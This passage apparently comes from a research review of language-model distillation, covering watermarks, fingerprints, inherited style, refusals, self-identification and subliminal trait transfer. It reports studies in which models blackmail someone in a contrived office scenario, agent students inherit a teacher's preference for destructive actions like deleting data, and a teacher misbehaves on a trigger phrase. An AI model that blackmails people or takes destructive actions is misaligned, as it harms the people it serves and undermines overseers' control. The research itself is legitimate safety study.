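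The method builds on *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), which makes a teacher's text harmful to students. It chooses tokens that are likely under the teacher but would raise a proxy student's loss on a chosen task. In mathematics tests, the teacher still solved 70% of the problems, while students trained on its text did worse than they had before distillation. Raising the sampling temperature had the same effect on students only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, so this effect did not require a shared initialization either.

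Planted marks do not always survive distillation. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared students trained on marked responses with students trained on matching clean ones. It tested three ways of marking text, including a radioactive watermark and the antidistillation fingerprint, and the marks did not consistently produce detectable evidence. The students were limited to 1,000 queries, while the main experiment of Sander and colleagues used 100 times as many instructions. Some students also learned from the teacher's answers indirectly. One procedure turned the answers into pairs of better and worse responses, so the student was no longer trained simply to reproduce the marked tokens.

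### False alarms

Accusing a company of copying a model requires a low and well-understood rate of false alarms. The p-values are valid only if a model that never trained on the marked text has no connection with the secret key. The way the owner runs the test can break this condition. Sander and colleagues prompted students with watermarked text, and a student can repeat phrases from its prompt, including their green tokens. Without a correction, students that had never trained on watermarked text got an average p-value below $10^{-30}$, which is overwhelming but false evidence that they had. When the researchers scored each combination of tokens only once and skipped any that the student could have copied from the prompt, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected from a valid test.

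Testing a few unmarked models gives only weak evidence that false alarms are rare. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) reports no false alarms among ten unmarked teachers, and an upper bound of 25.89% on the false-alarm rate at 95% confidence. At that rate, ten models would still produce no false alarms 5% of the time, since $0.741^{10} \approx 0.05$.

In the same work, the researchers tried 100 keys, and two of them caused all the false alarms. One flagged 18 of 30 unmarked models. Independently trained models gave nearly the same scores under a fixed key, so a key that gave a false alarm on one model gave false alarms on many. The nominal error rate holds on average over keys, so it may not hold for the one key an owner has already deployed. Owners can reduce this risk by testing a key on unrelated models before deploying it.

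*Watermark Basins* (2026) reports a check of how often a test that needs only a suspect model's text makes false accusations. Across 100 keys and 65 combinations of unmarked model and sampling temperature, the share of false accusations matched the chosen threshold after a correction for patterns that came from the task itself.

### Fingerprints nobody planted

Model outputs also have recognizable patterns that no one designed. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, had same-size models from six families continue the openings of web pages, then trained a classifier on a million texts from each family to identify which one had produced a new text. It was right 85.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. A classifier that used only counts of word pieces was right 49.2% of the time. Some of the identifying patterns came from each developer's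 training data, such as Mistral's Markdown headings.

Suzuki and colleagues then removed the differences one by one by training their own models on the same 100 billion tokens. Random guessing among three models would now be correct 33.3% of the time.

| What differed between the three models | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 55.6% |
| Learning rate | 49.4% |
| Random seed (initial weights and order of the data) | 46.1% |
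| Initial weights only | 39.9% |

Initialization alone left a faint trace in the text, and the order of the training data seems to have left a stronger one, at least in word choice.

Habits that no one deliberately planted in a model could help to identify a student's teacher. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, report that a model's fingerprint remains detectable in distilled models and even in LoRA adaptations of a single base model. Proving where a model came from is harder than recognizing it, however, because two models can write alike if they trained on the same web pages. A test for distillation therefore has to show a closer resemblance than independent training would produce.

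*A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) describes a test for distillation. The teacher's owner gives an auditor a set of questions, ideally from the logs of the suspected copying. The auditor collects the teacher's written reasoning on them, examines the suspect model's next-token probabilities or its text, and returns a p-value. Current methods of detecting distillation often rely on a mark planted in advance, according to *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

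### How companies detect distillation

Evidence of distillation can also come from records of requests to the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies. The "behavioral fingerprinting" it mentions looks for patterns in incoming requests, such as thousands of variations of one prompt, rather than marks in a finished student. With such records, a company can detect a campaign before the student exists, as Anthropic says happened with MiniMax, but it cannot tell which answers were used in training.

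In a 2026 joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI likewise recommend that AI companies monitor prompts, accounts and traffic. They also recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers so that models trained on them improve less. Antidistillation sampling is one way to do this, but how well it works depends on the copier's training method. In tests reported in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, it strongly hindered one extraction procedure but had little effect on two others, including the simplest, which trains the student directly on the teacher's answers.

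## Style, safety behavior and faults inherited by language models

The laboratories that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude presumably wanted its abilities, but a student model trained on another model's text can also acquire that model's style, refusals, political evasions, mistakes and even its name, much as image classifiers inherit their teachers' biases. A reader can sometimes see these traits in the training text, or guess them from its tone or from the sort of character who would write that way. The transfer is more surprising in the few cases where a reader would find no sign of the trait.

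### Style before ability

In early 2023, many developers believed they could nearly match ChatGPT by fine-tuning an open model on ChatGPT's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

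Tests of knowledge contradicted the crowd workers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% before imitation and 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The imitators had learned how ChatGPT writes:

| Measure | LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
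| Adds a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The last column compares ChatGPT with itself, so it shows roughly the closest possible match. All these habits are visible in the training text. The imitation models picked up ChatGPT's tone almost completely from the smallest amount of data in the table, and more data did not add knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use what it learned in pretraining, so a student that imitates a better-informed teacher may learn to guess.

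Imitation worked better on a narrow target. The same LLaMA reached 27% after training on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written to resemble the test.

Distilled reasoning models have since weakened the general conclusion. In 2025 DeepSeek released six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, trained on 800,000 examples that included written reasoning from its much larger R1 model. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* that the 32-billion-parameter version outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and programming. This result contradicts the earlier conclusion less than it seems to, because the students started from much stronger models than LLaMA and their training examples showed them how to work through the kind of problem on which they were later tested.

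### Mistakes and overconfidence

A teacher's mistakes can pass to the student along with its skills. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a deliberately introduced mistake would transfer. They fine-tuned teachers to score eight items and return a list with one entry for each, using data in which a fifth of the lists stopped after the seventh item. The teachers made this error in 19% to 22% of their answers, but the students made it at most once in 808 answers.

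Students trained on the teachers' text made the error about as often as the teachers did. Anyone could have found the error in that text by counting the items.

In on-policy distillation, using the ordinary divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, as the loss raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 points within 42 training steps, while the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, raised it by less than 0.05 points.

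Suppose the student makes the error with probability $a$ and the teacher with probability $b$. In a simplified model of this one decision, the push on the student's log-odds of making the error is proportional to

$$\text{ordinary:}\quad b - a \qquad\qquad \text{reverse:}\quad a(1-a)\left(\ln\frac{b}{1-b} - \ln\frac{a}{1-a}\right)$$

With $b = 0.2$ and $a = 0.0007$, the ordinary push is 0.199 and the reverse push is 0.004, almost 50 times smaller. The reverse push is multiplied by $a$, so it hardly changes a choice that the student rarely makes. Li and colleagues checked this by increasing the reverse gradient to the size of the ordinary one, only at the error decision. The error then transferred in both pairs of models they tried. The formula predicts which loss transmits the error, but not how fast the error transfers.

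The reverse loss delays such errors more than it prevents them. After 210 steps, three of eight runs with one pair of models had acquired the mistake at the teacher's rate. Qwen3 students that already made the mistake in 0.11% of their answers learned it from the teacher within 42 steps. A common test did not detect the mistake in Qwen3 students because the test always took the most probable token.

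A student model can inherit overconfidence in a similar way. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines questions that students answered correctly before distillation but incorrectly afterwards. In one recurring failure, students confidently made up information. The paper attributes this to a teacher whose training had rewarded it for answering as if it were certain. A reader might notice the confident tone but could not tell from it alone which claims were unfounded.

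### Refusals

Gudibande and colleagues found one clear benefit of imitation. Student models trained on more ChatGPT text produced less toxic outputs, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. The training conversations presumably included refusals.

Distillation often makes a student less safe when the transfer set has no harmful requests, even if the teacher refuses such requests. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues used 15,000 ordinary instructions to distill larger models into three small models of the same families, which their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests (*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, 2026). The table gives the share of harmful requests that each student answered on two tests. The "answers only" students trained on the same instructions and reference answers without a teacher.

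| Student | Test | Before | Answers only | With teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.18% | 22.50% | 39.75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.72% | 28.71% | 30.86% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.56% | 13.25% | 19.56% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.04% | 53.18% | 51.36% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.69% | 31.94% | 30.81% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.29% | 41.67% | 40.99% |

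In the last three rows, the loss was about the same with and without the teacher, so most of it looks like forgetting during further training rather than a fault inherited from the teacher. The teacher's probabilities on harmless instructions evidently did little to keep the student refusing harmful ones.

The format of the training text also mattered. The figures above come from text with the special markers that divide a conversation into turns, and the safety tests used the same markers. Without them, distillation raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate only to 19.18%. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the format of the student's input, but the student's and teacher's formats seem to interact. Gemma's rate was 18.33% with markers only in the student's input, 16.90% with markers only in the teacher's, and 51.36% with markers in both.

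A student's unsafe behavior is harder to explain when its teacher is also permissive. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), a student trained on a medical model's answers gave unsafe replies to 43 of 50 harmful prompts, up from 23 before that training. But the teacher, which the paper describes as aligned, gave unsafe replies to 33 of the 50. The student may have copied this permissiveness, lost its own refusal behavior, or both.

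DeepSeek's distilled models raise the same difficulty, since their teacher, R1, complied with all 50 harmful prompts in one test. Zhang and colleagues used Chinese-language tests to compare each of the six students with the model it started from. Accuracy at recognizing risky content fell by 3.5 to 9.8 points in four students and rose by 2.9 and 7.3 points in the other two. Refusal rates on risky questions changed by less than five points for all six.

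With reasoning models, the fault can be in the reasoning that precedes a harmless answer. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that students trained only on R1's safe responses still produced harmful ones. The reasoning in the safe responses contained five kinds of risky pattern, including a lack of awareness that the request was dangerous. Removing every example with such a pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data.

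A distilled model's refusals can also be brittle. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) finds that for some prompts, the first sentence of a distilled model's reasoning determines whether it will refuse, and that openings with nearly the same meaning consistently lead to opposite outcomes. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the decision forms more gradually. The paper suggests that a student trained to imitate reasoning may learn the form of deliberation without all of its function. Gudibande and colleagues found something similar for facts.

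Distillation designed to teach refusal can work well. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher pushed so hard toward refusal that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Students trained on-policy learned the teacher's safety behavior but did not refuse harmless requests.

### Students that give another model's name

In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named another company as their developer. Five of the 11 named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one company. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that misidentified themselves mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

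A model that claims to be another company's model may have trained on that model's outputs. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) uses such contradictions about identity to estimate how much distillation went into a model. Under adversarial questioning, Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Claude, and the paper concludes that it had absorbed much of Claude's safety training. But Microsoft's Phi-4 did not get the highest score on this measure, even though its developers used GPT outputs to build it.

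*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* (2026) shows how a student can adopt a name that is not in its training text. The researchers collected several teachers' answers to 1,000 everyday questions and deleted every item that mentioned a model or a laboratory. They fine-tuned open models on the rest and then asked them who they were. The table gives the results for OLMo-3-32B, a pretrained model without any earlier training as an assistant.

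| Source of the 1,000 answers | Calls itself GPT | Calls itself Claude |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| Human writers | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not reported | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not reported | 54.0% |

The researchers think the student recognizes the teacher's style. Web text contains many chatbot answers labeled with the chatbot's name, so a recently pretrained model has already been trained on examples of Claude's writing alongside its name. ChatGPT is mentioned 62.8 million times in OLMo-3's pretraining text. Training on GPT-4o's answers made every base model significantly more likely to call itself GPT, except Pythia, the oldest model tested. Fine-tuned models also tended to identify themselves as older, more widely discussed versions than the one that had taught them.

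To test the style explanation, the researchers had another model rewrite Claude's answers in "caveman" English, with sentences such as "Brazil have many cities." This removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three students. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 of its 66 points, so the content must have contributed too.

A reader could therefore have inferred the name from the tone. The result also makes a model's wrong name for itself weaker evidence of distillation, because training on answers written by humans raised the share of responses claiming to be GPT by 20 percentage points. The experiment was small, with one training run per condition and 22 questions, each asked eight times.

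A model may adopt another model's name without adopting its positions. A large Qwen model called itself Claude in 40.3% of answers but did not share Claude's positions on China. It described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers to one question, whereas Claude hedged every time.

### Three inherited traits in Gemini

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model on answers that an earlier model wrote, which is sampled-token distillation. This stage shapes much of a model's character. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that Gemini models with only pretraining and this fine-tuning scored much like the released versions on safety tests. Deleting the answers that show an unwanted trait often fails to remove it from the new model.

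In June 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies how language models work internally, investigated why. It chose three "hereditary" traits that Gemini had and other models lacked:

- **Negative emotion.** The researchers told the model again and again that it was wrong, and another model rated the distress in its replies from 0 to 10.
- **Date confusion.** Asked to summarize documents dated 2026, Gemini sometimes doubted that the year was really 2026. The test had 800 such requests.
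- **Blackmail.** In a highly contrived office scenario, the model has the chance to blackmail someone to get its way.

The researchers compared Gemini's training pipeline with that of Olmo 3, an open model that does not show the traits, by swapping one part at a time. They trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash four times on the same 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's training data, using a different set of answers each time. One set was Olmo's original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other sets.

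Blackmail and date confusion persisted when Gemini 3 Flash trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when it trained on Olmo's original answers or on answers from Kimi or GLM. The prompts were identical, so the difference must have come from the answers. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed from Gemini's to Olmo's, and the source of the answers hardly mattered.

The researchers then mixed the two sets of answers. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, while blackmail emerged with fewer of them. Small groups of prompts controlled each trait. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts for which either model's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 for which either answer involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers for such a group and Olmo's for everything else produced the trait, and the reverse removed it. But deleting the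 group and keeping Gemini's answers to all other prompts had almost no effect.

Deletion and replacement differ because a replacement answer shows the student another way to behave, while after a deletion, related habits can still shape its behavior. Blackmail transferred especially easily. Gemini's answers to 89 prompts that one of the models had refused made up less than 1% of the data but were enough to increase blackmail.

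The team had listed seven possible reasons why filtering fails. The verdicts below apply to blackmail and date confusion.

| Hypothesis | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter and grow into stronger forms | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning passes on the trait through unrelated data | Unlikely, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights |
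| The student learns that it is Gemini and adopts what its pretraining text said about Gemini | Unlikely in a simple form, since the three traits behaved differently |
| The student infers a whole character from the answers, and that character has the trait | Still possible, with mild support from the smooth mixing results |
| The training prompts leave the behavior open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Contradicted, since changing only the answers changed the trait |
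| Certain prompts cause the trait whoever answers them | Contradicted for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixed the trait, whatever the later data | Contradicted, since Olmo's answers removed it |

A simple copying account does not fit either. The students were less confused about dates than their teachers but blackmailed more often.

The team thinks the blackmail arises because Gemini tends to play along with fictional situations, and a student that learns this tendency treats the office scenario the same way. A reader could perhaps predict the blackmail from the role-play, but only after knowing that the two were connected. The trait involving dates is easier to explain, since part of the evidence was in answers that mentioned dates. But the trait survived without those answers, so milder hints elsewhere must have been enough. Olmo's lack of blackmail is weak evidence about its character,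 because it almost never noticed the opportunity.

Rosser and Lee suggest in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that such failures may also occur because the model already has the habit before fine-tuning. They scored about 25,000 of Olmo's training documents by how much each seemed to contribute to one of seven habits, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. Except for refusals, this generally had little more effect than removing documents at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents combined words such as "feelings" with "valid", but removing the top 10% did not stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid. Deleting all the bold formatting from the training text did not reduce the model's use of bold.

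Training on programming problems alone also brought out a liberal lean and a habit of presenting both sides. Rosser and Lee conclude that Olmo had probably learned several assistant characters earlier, and that almost any assistant-like data brings them out. Filtering did work in a test with a known cause, where half the data was harmful financial advice. Removing the documents that a language model flagged cut the resulting misbehavior from 18.72% to zero. Refusal was the main habit that fine-tuning seemed to teach through identifiable examples.

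### The same traits in open models, and Chinese censorship

An independent replication repeated the Gemini experiment with open models. Teacher and student came from different families, which largely rules out subliminal learning. The teachers answered 20,000 prompts like those in Olmo's data, and the replication covered negative emotion, blackmail and Chinese censorship, with these results:

| Trait | Teacher | Student | Before training | After training | After deleting related examples |
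|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Gemma 4 31B (about 100%) | Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 4.7% | 25.8% | 26.2% |
| Blackmail | Gemma 4 31B (about 100%) | Qwen3.5-9B, pretrained only | Not reported | 0–1% | Not reported |
| Denying documented facts about China | Qwen3.5-9B (about 44%) | Llama 3.2 3B, pretrained only | About 1% | Over 30% | About 35% |

Gemma 3 27B also passed its negative emotion to a pretrained Qwen model. The student averaged 0.68 on the ten-point scale even after a filter removed every answer with any trace of distress, about 1,000 of the 20,000. A stricter filter that removed twice as many answers lowered the average only to 0.63. Both averages were higher than that of a student taught by Llama, but the distress was much milder than Gemma's. Deleting all answers that mentioned Google or Gemma made no difference, so the effect was not simply a result of the student identifying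 itself as Gemma.

Here, too, removing the 844 role-play prompts left the student's blackmail rate unchanged, but replacing Gemma's answers to them with those of a Qwen model that rarely blackmails lowered it to 8.7%.

Censorship is the clearest of the three cases in which a student picks up a habit that its training text does not show. A classifier found only 4 sensitive items about China among the 20,000, and deleting them made no difference. The student still denied about a third of the documented facts on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. More general political content may have contributed. Adding 660 questions about China with Qwen's answers raised the denial rate to 48%, while adding the same questions with a more honest model's answers lowered it to about 5%.

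In an experiment by the company CTGT, by contrast, a student model did not inherit its teacher's censorship. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that CTGT distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash into a model for financial reasoning and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each containing a question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. The DeepSeek model refused sensitive questions or gave answers favorable to the Chinese government, but the student did neither. CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* notes that the distillation data contained nothing sensitive about China.

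That detail doesn't explain the difference, since the Qwen data contained almost nothing of the kind either. Two other differences might explain it. CTGT's data covered one narrow subject, while the Qwen answers covered many. CTGT's student was also a finished assistant with an established way of answering such questions, while the Llama student had only been pretrained and had few settled habits. The Qwen model that called itself Claude but still answered questions about Taiwan as before was also a finished assistant. Blackmail is an exception, since it passed to the finished Nemotron but not to the pretrained Qwen. CTGT tested one pair of models and did not look for the mechanism.

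### A preference with no visible trace

Filters also failed to stop the transfer of traits in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a teacher preferred destructive actions such as deleting data. The researchers used a list of keywords to remove the records that showed this preference, then trained students on the rest. A language model then checked the 1,200 remaining records and found one destructive command, to purge records, which the keyword filter had missed.

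Removing that record did not reduce the transfer. The students' average rate of destructive choices was 35.5% before and 41.8% after, though the figures vary greatly between runs. One student's rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8% when a single record out of 1,200 was removed, which is more likely due to chance than to the record.

Other results from the same work limit the claim. Students of a teacher that preferred reversible actions chose them in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the untrained model. However, the filter had not removed reversible actions from the text, so the students may simply have imitated what they read. A third teacher was destructive mainly when a trigger phrase was present, and its students inherited none of this behavior. That teacher was destructive in only half of its training examples, so the preference may have been too weak to pass on.

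## How hidden trait transfer resembles and differs from dark knowledge

In the experiment that introduced subliminal learning, Alex Cloud and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to love a particular animal or tree, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 on the lists. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on their paper in *Nature*, reports that the student then named its teacher's favorite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite. Traits also transferred through code. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations. Transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. The effect can be even larger in open models. In *Why Ghost Outputs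 Teach* (2026), Li, Ying and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on a cat-loving teacher's numbers. It then chose cats as its favorite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% after training on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

The mechanism is hard to isolate in a language model because the same output layer produces both the numbers that transmit the trait and the animal names that reveal it. Cloud and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits, using separate outputs to transmit the trait and to reveal it.

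### Learning digits from meaningless outputs

Kitkana and Arora repeated the digit experiment 100 times. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs, of which ten are the usual class logits and three are auxiliary logits. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the teacher and the student identical random weights.
2. Train the teacher on 50,000 labeled digits, using only its ten class logits.
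3. Show both networks 60,000 images of random pixels, and train the student to match the teacher's auxiliary logits, converted to probabilities.
4. Test the student's ten class logits on real digits.

The student had never trained on a digit, a label or a class output, yet it recognized 55.28% of test digits on average, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give about 10%.

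The auxiliary logits have no assigned meaning, and the teacher's training loss does not include them. Their values still change during training because the network computes them from the same last hidden layer as the class logits, and learning to classify digits changes that layer. The student has to change its own hidden layers to match the new values.

In the omitted-digit experiment, every target included a number for the missing digit. The student could learn from these numbers even though it was smaller than its teacher and so could not have shared its starting weights. In the auxiliary experiment, the targets included no number for any digit. Someone with only the noise images and the three logits for each could fit a network to them, but would not know which of its outputs should mean "3". The student's class outputs already correspond to the teacher's because its class layer starts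 out identical to the teacher's.

A network with one hidden unit shows how the transfer works. For an input $x$, the hidden unit computes $h = wx$, the class logit is $2h$ and the auxiliary logit is $-h$. Teacher and student both start with $w = 1$, and training on the task raises the teacher's $w$ to 3. For the input 1, the teacher's auxiliary logit is then −3 and the student's is −1. If the student's output weights stay fixed, it can match the teacher's auxiliary logit only by raising $w$ to 3. This also raises its class logit from 2 to 6, the same as the teacher's, although the student was never trained to match the class logit.

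### The one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about students that start with the same weights as their teacher. If the teacher takes a small step away from those weights, then one small step of training the student on the teacher's outputs, for any input, cannot move the student in a direction opposed to the teacher's step.

Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, rederive this for the digit network. Write $\Delta_T$ for the change in the teacher's weights, and $J$ for the matrix that says how much each imitated output changes when each weight changes slightly. The gap between the teacher's outputs and the student's is then about $J\Delta_T$. With half the squared error as the loss, a training step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

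$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

To see whether the two changes point the same way, take their inner product, which is positive when they do and negative when they point in opposing directions:

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This square cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's training left these outputs unchanged on this input, in which case the student does not move. If the teacher's own change was a small gradient step on some task, a student that moves partly in the same direction also lowers its loss on that task, to a first approximation. The argument does not use the content of the input or the meaning of the outputs, so it applies to noise inputs and to auxiliary logits.

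The theorem covers only one small step and doesn't specify how far the student moves. In practice, both networks train for hundreds of steps, and the gradients change as the student moves away from its starting point. Kitkana and Arora tested whether the alignment lasts. At each step, they compared the gradient of the student's loss on the auxiliary logits, $g_d$, with the gradient it would have had if it had been learning digits, $g_t$. The cosine similarity between the two was positive in 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, so on average they were almost perpendicular.

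This small overlap was enough to cause the learning. Whenever the two gradients agreed, Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part before updating the student:

$$\tilde{g}_d = g_d - \frac{g_d \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert^2}\, g_t$$

The student matched the auxiliary logits just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.14%, about the rate of guessing. Liminal training, a milder remedy, penalizes the student for moving away from its initial outputs and relaxes the penalty later. It lowered the accuracy only from 55.28% to 48.97%. Removing the shared part exactly requires labeled examples of the trait, and a developer would not have these without knowing what the teacher is passing on.

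### Which weights have to match

The theorem assumes that the teacher and student start with the same weights. Brockers and colleagues tested which weights matter by giving the student new random values in one part of the network at a time.

- **Hidden layers.** With one or both hidden layers redrawn, the student learned less efficiently, but it learned digits again once there were enough auxiliary logits.
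- **Auxiliary layer.** Redrawing the weights that produce the auxiliary logits severely disrupted the transfer.
- **Class layer.** Redrawing the weights that produce the class logits left the student at chance, however many auxiliary logits it matched.

The one-unit network behaves the same way. A student that starts at $w = 0.5$ instead of 1 still ends at 3. A student whose auxiliary weight is 1 instead of −1 reaches the target of −3 by moving $w$ to −3, which makes its class logit −6. A student whose class weight is −2 learns $w = 3$, but its class logit is also −6 because distillation never trains the class weight.

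When the teacher and student shared only the two output layers, transfer still occurred if the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher. It also occurred with a convolutional student, though Brockers and colleagues had to use smooth random patterns for that student because independent random pixels did not reliably activate its filters. The student had to be roughly as expressive as the teacher. Students that were too narrow could not reproduce the teacher's signal, and students that were too wide fitted the noise images without generalizing.

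Shared initialization was not sufficient either. The student's class layer stays at its starting values, so for transfer to work, the teacher's class layer must stay close to those values during training. In very wide networks, the teacher's class layer and the student's auxiliary layer both drifted from their starting values, and the student's accuracy collapsed even though the networks started out identical.

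Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with one hidden layer and concluded instead that shared initialization is a strict prerequisite. Their student scored 75.16% with the teacher's initialization and 9.52% with a different one. The different initialization presumably gave the student new output layers as well as new hidden ones, and Brockers and colleagues found that a new class layer alone stops the transfer. The two results are therefore compatible, but they do not show that the hidden layers must match.

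Another test by Li and colleagues supports the idea that the output layers act as fixed readouts of the hidden layer. Training only the student's hidden layer, with both output layers frozen, gave 73.11%. Training only the auxiliary layer gave 8.37%, the same as no training.

They also explain why the number of auxiliary logits matters, by following one student step through to the class logits $z$ for a digit. For a teacher that took one gradient step on that digit, the change is

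$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\,\eta_T\, M M^\top \nabla_z \ell_T$$

where $\eta_T$ is the teacher's step size, $\nabla_z \ell_T$ is the gradient of the teacher's loss on the digit, and $M$ measures how strongly the auxiliary logits on a noise image and the class logits on the digit depend on the same weights. This is the theorem's square again, expressed in outputs instead of weights. The rank of $M$ cannot exceed the number of auxiliary logits, so a few of them let through only a few directions of change. In the experiment, accuracy rose steeply between one and ten auxiliary logits and then leveled off. Brockers and colleagues found that many noise images can partly make up for few logits. A single auxiliary logit supported an accuracy of about 83% when the student trained on enough noise, while adding logits with only 1,000 noise images per pass never got beyond about 29%.

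In Li and colleagues' test of hidden trait transfer, noise inputs transferred more than real digits did. In ordinary distillation, noise is a poor input for distilling a deep convolutional classifier. Their network is small and fully connected, and they argue that random pixels activate all the directions of its hidden layer while digits activate only some.

### Language models with different starting weights

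Brockers and colleagues suggest that a language model's number tokens may act as auxiliary outputs and its trait words as class outputs. If so, two models with similar output layers might pass traits to each other even if their other weights differ. The researchers did not test this on language models, but later evidence shows that such transfer occurs between models with different initial weights, usually much more weakly.

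*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports tests on Pythia and OLMo models. Teachers that had learned to prefer an animal wrote number sequences, and students trained on those sequences under many settings. The table gives the share of students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and those students' typical gain over their matched controls. Chance would rarely produce a share above 5%.

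| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

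Transfer therefore does not require a shared initialization, but sharing one makes a large difference for Pythia models. It mattered less for OLMo models, where the median gain was 2.1 points when models shared initial weights but not pretraining text, and 3.4 points when they shared pretraining text but not initial weights. The largest gain between Pythia models that shared neither was 61 points, so transfer can be strong even where it is usually weak. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, which makes them less relevant to practical distillation.

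Much of the signal in Pythia lay in simple number frequencies. The researchers counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's lists with a random draw from these frequencies. Although each number was drawn independently of its neighbors, the new lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across answers greatly reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so how much of the signal lies in the frequencies seems to depend on the model. Where the frequencies carry the signal, a reader could detect an unusual list by counting, but could not tell from the counts alone that the teacher's favorite animal is an elephant.

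Transfer also depends on the student's stage of pretraining. When students were trained on the teacher's full probabilities, teachers taken after 2,000 steps of pretraining passed their preference to students from much later in pretraining, but late teachers passed almost nothing to a student taken after 2,000 steps. Finding no transfer between one pair of models is therefore weak evidence that neither can pass a trait to any other model.

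### Disputes over the mechanism

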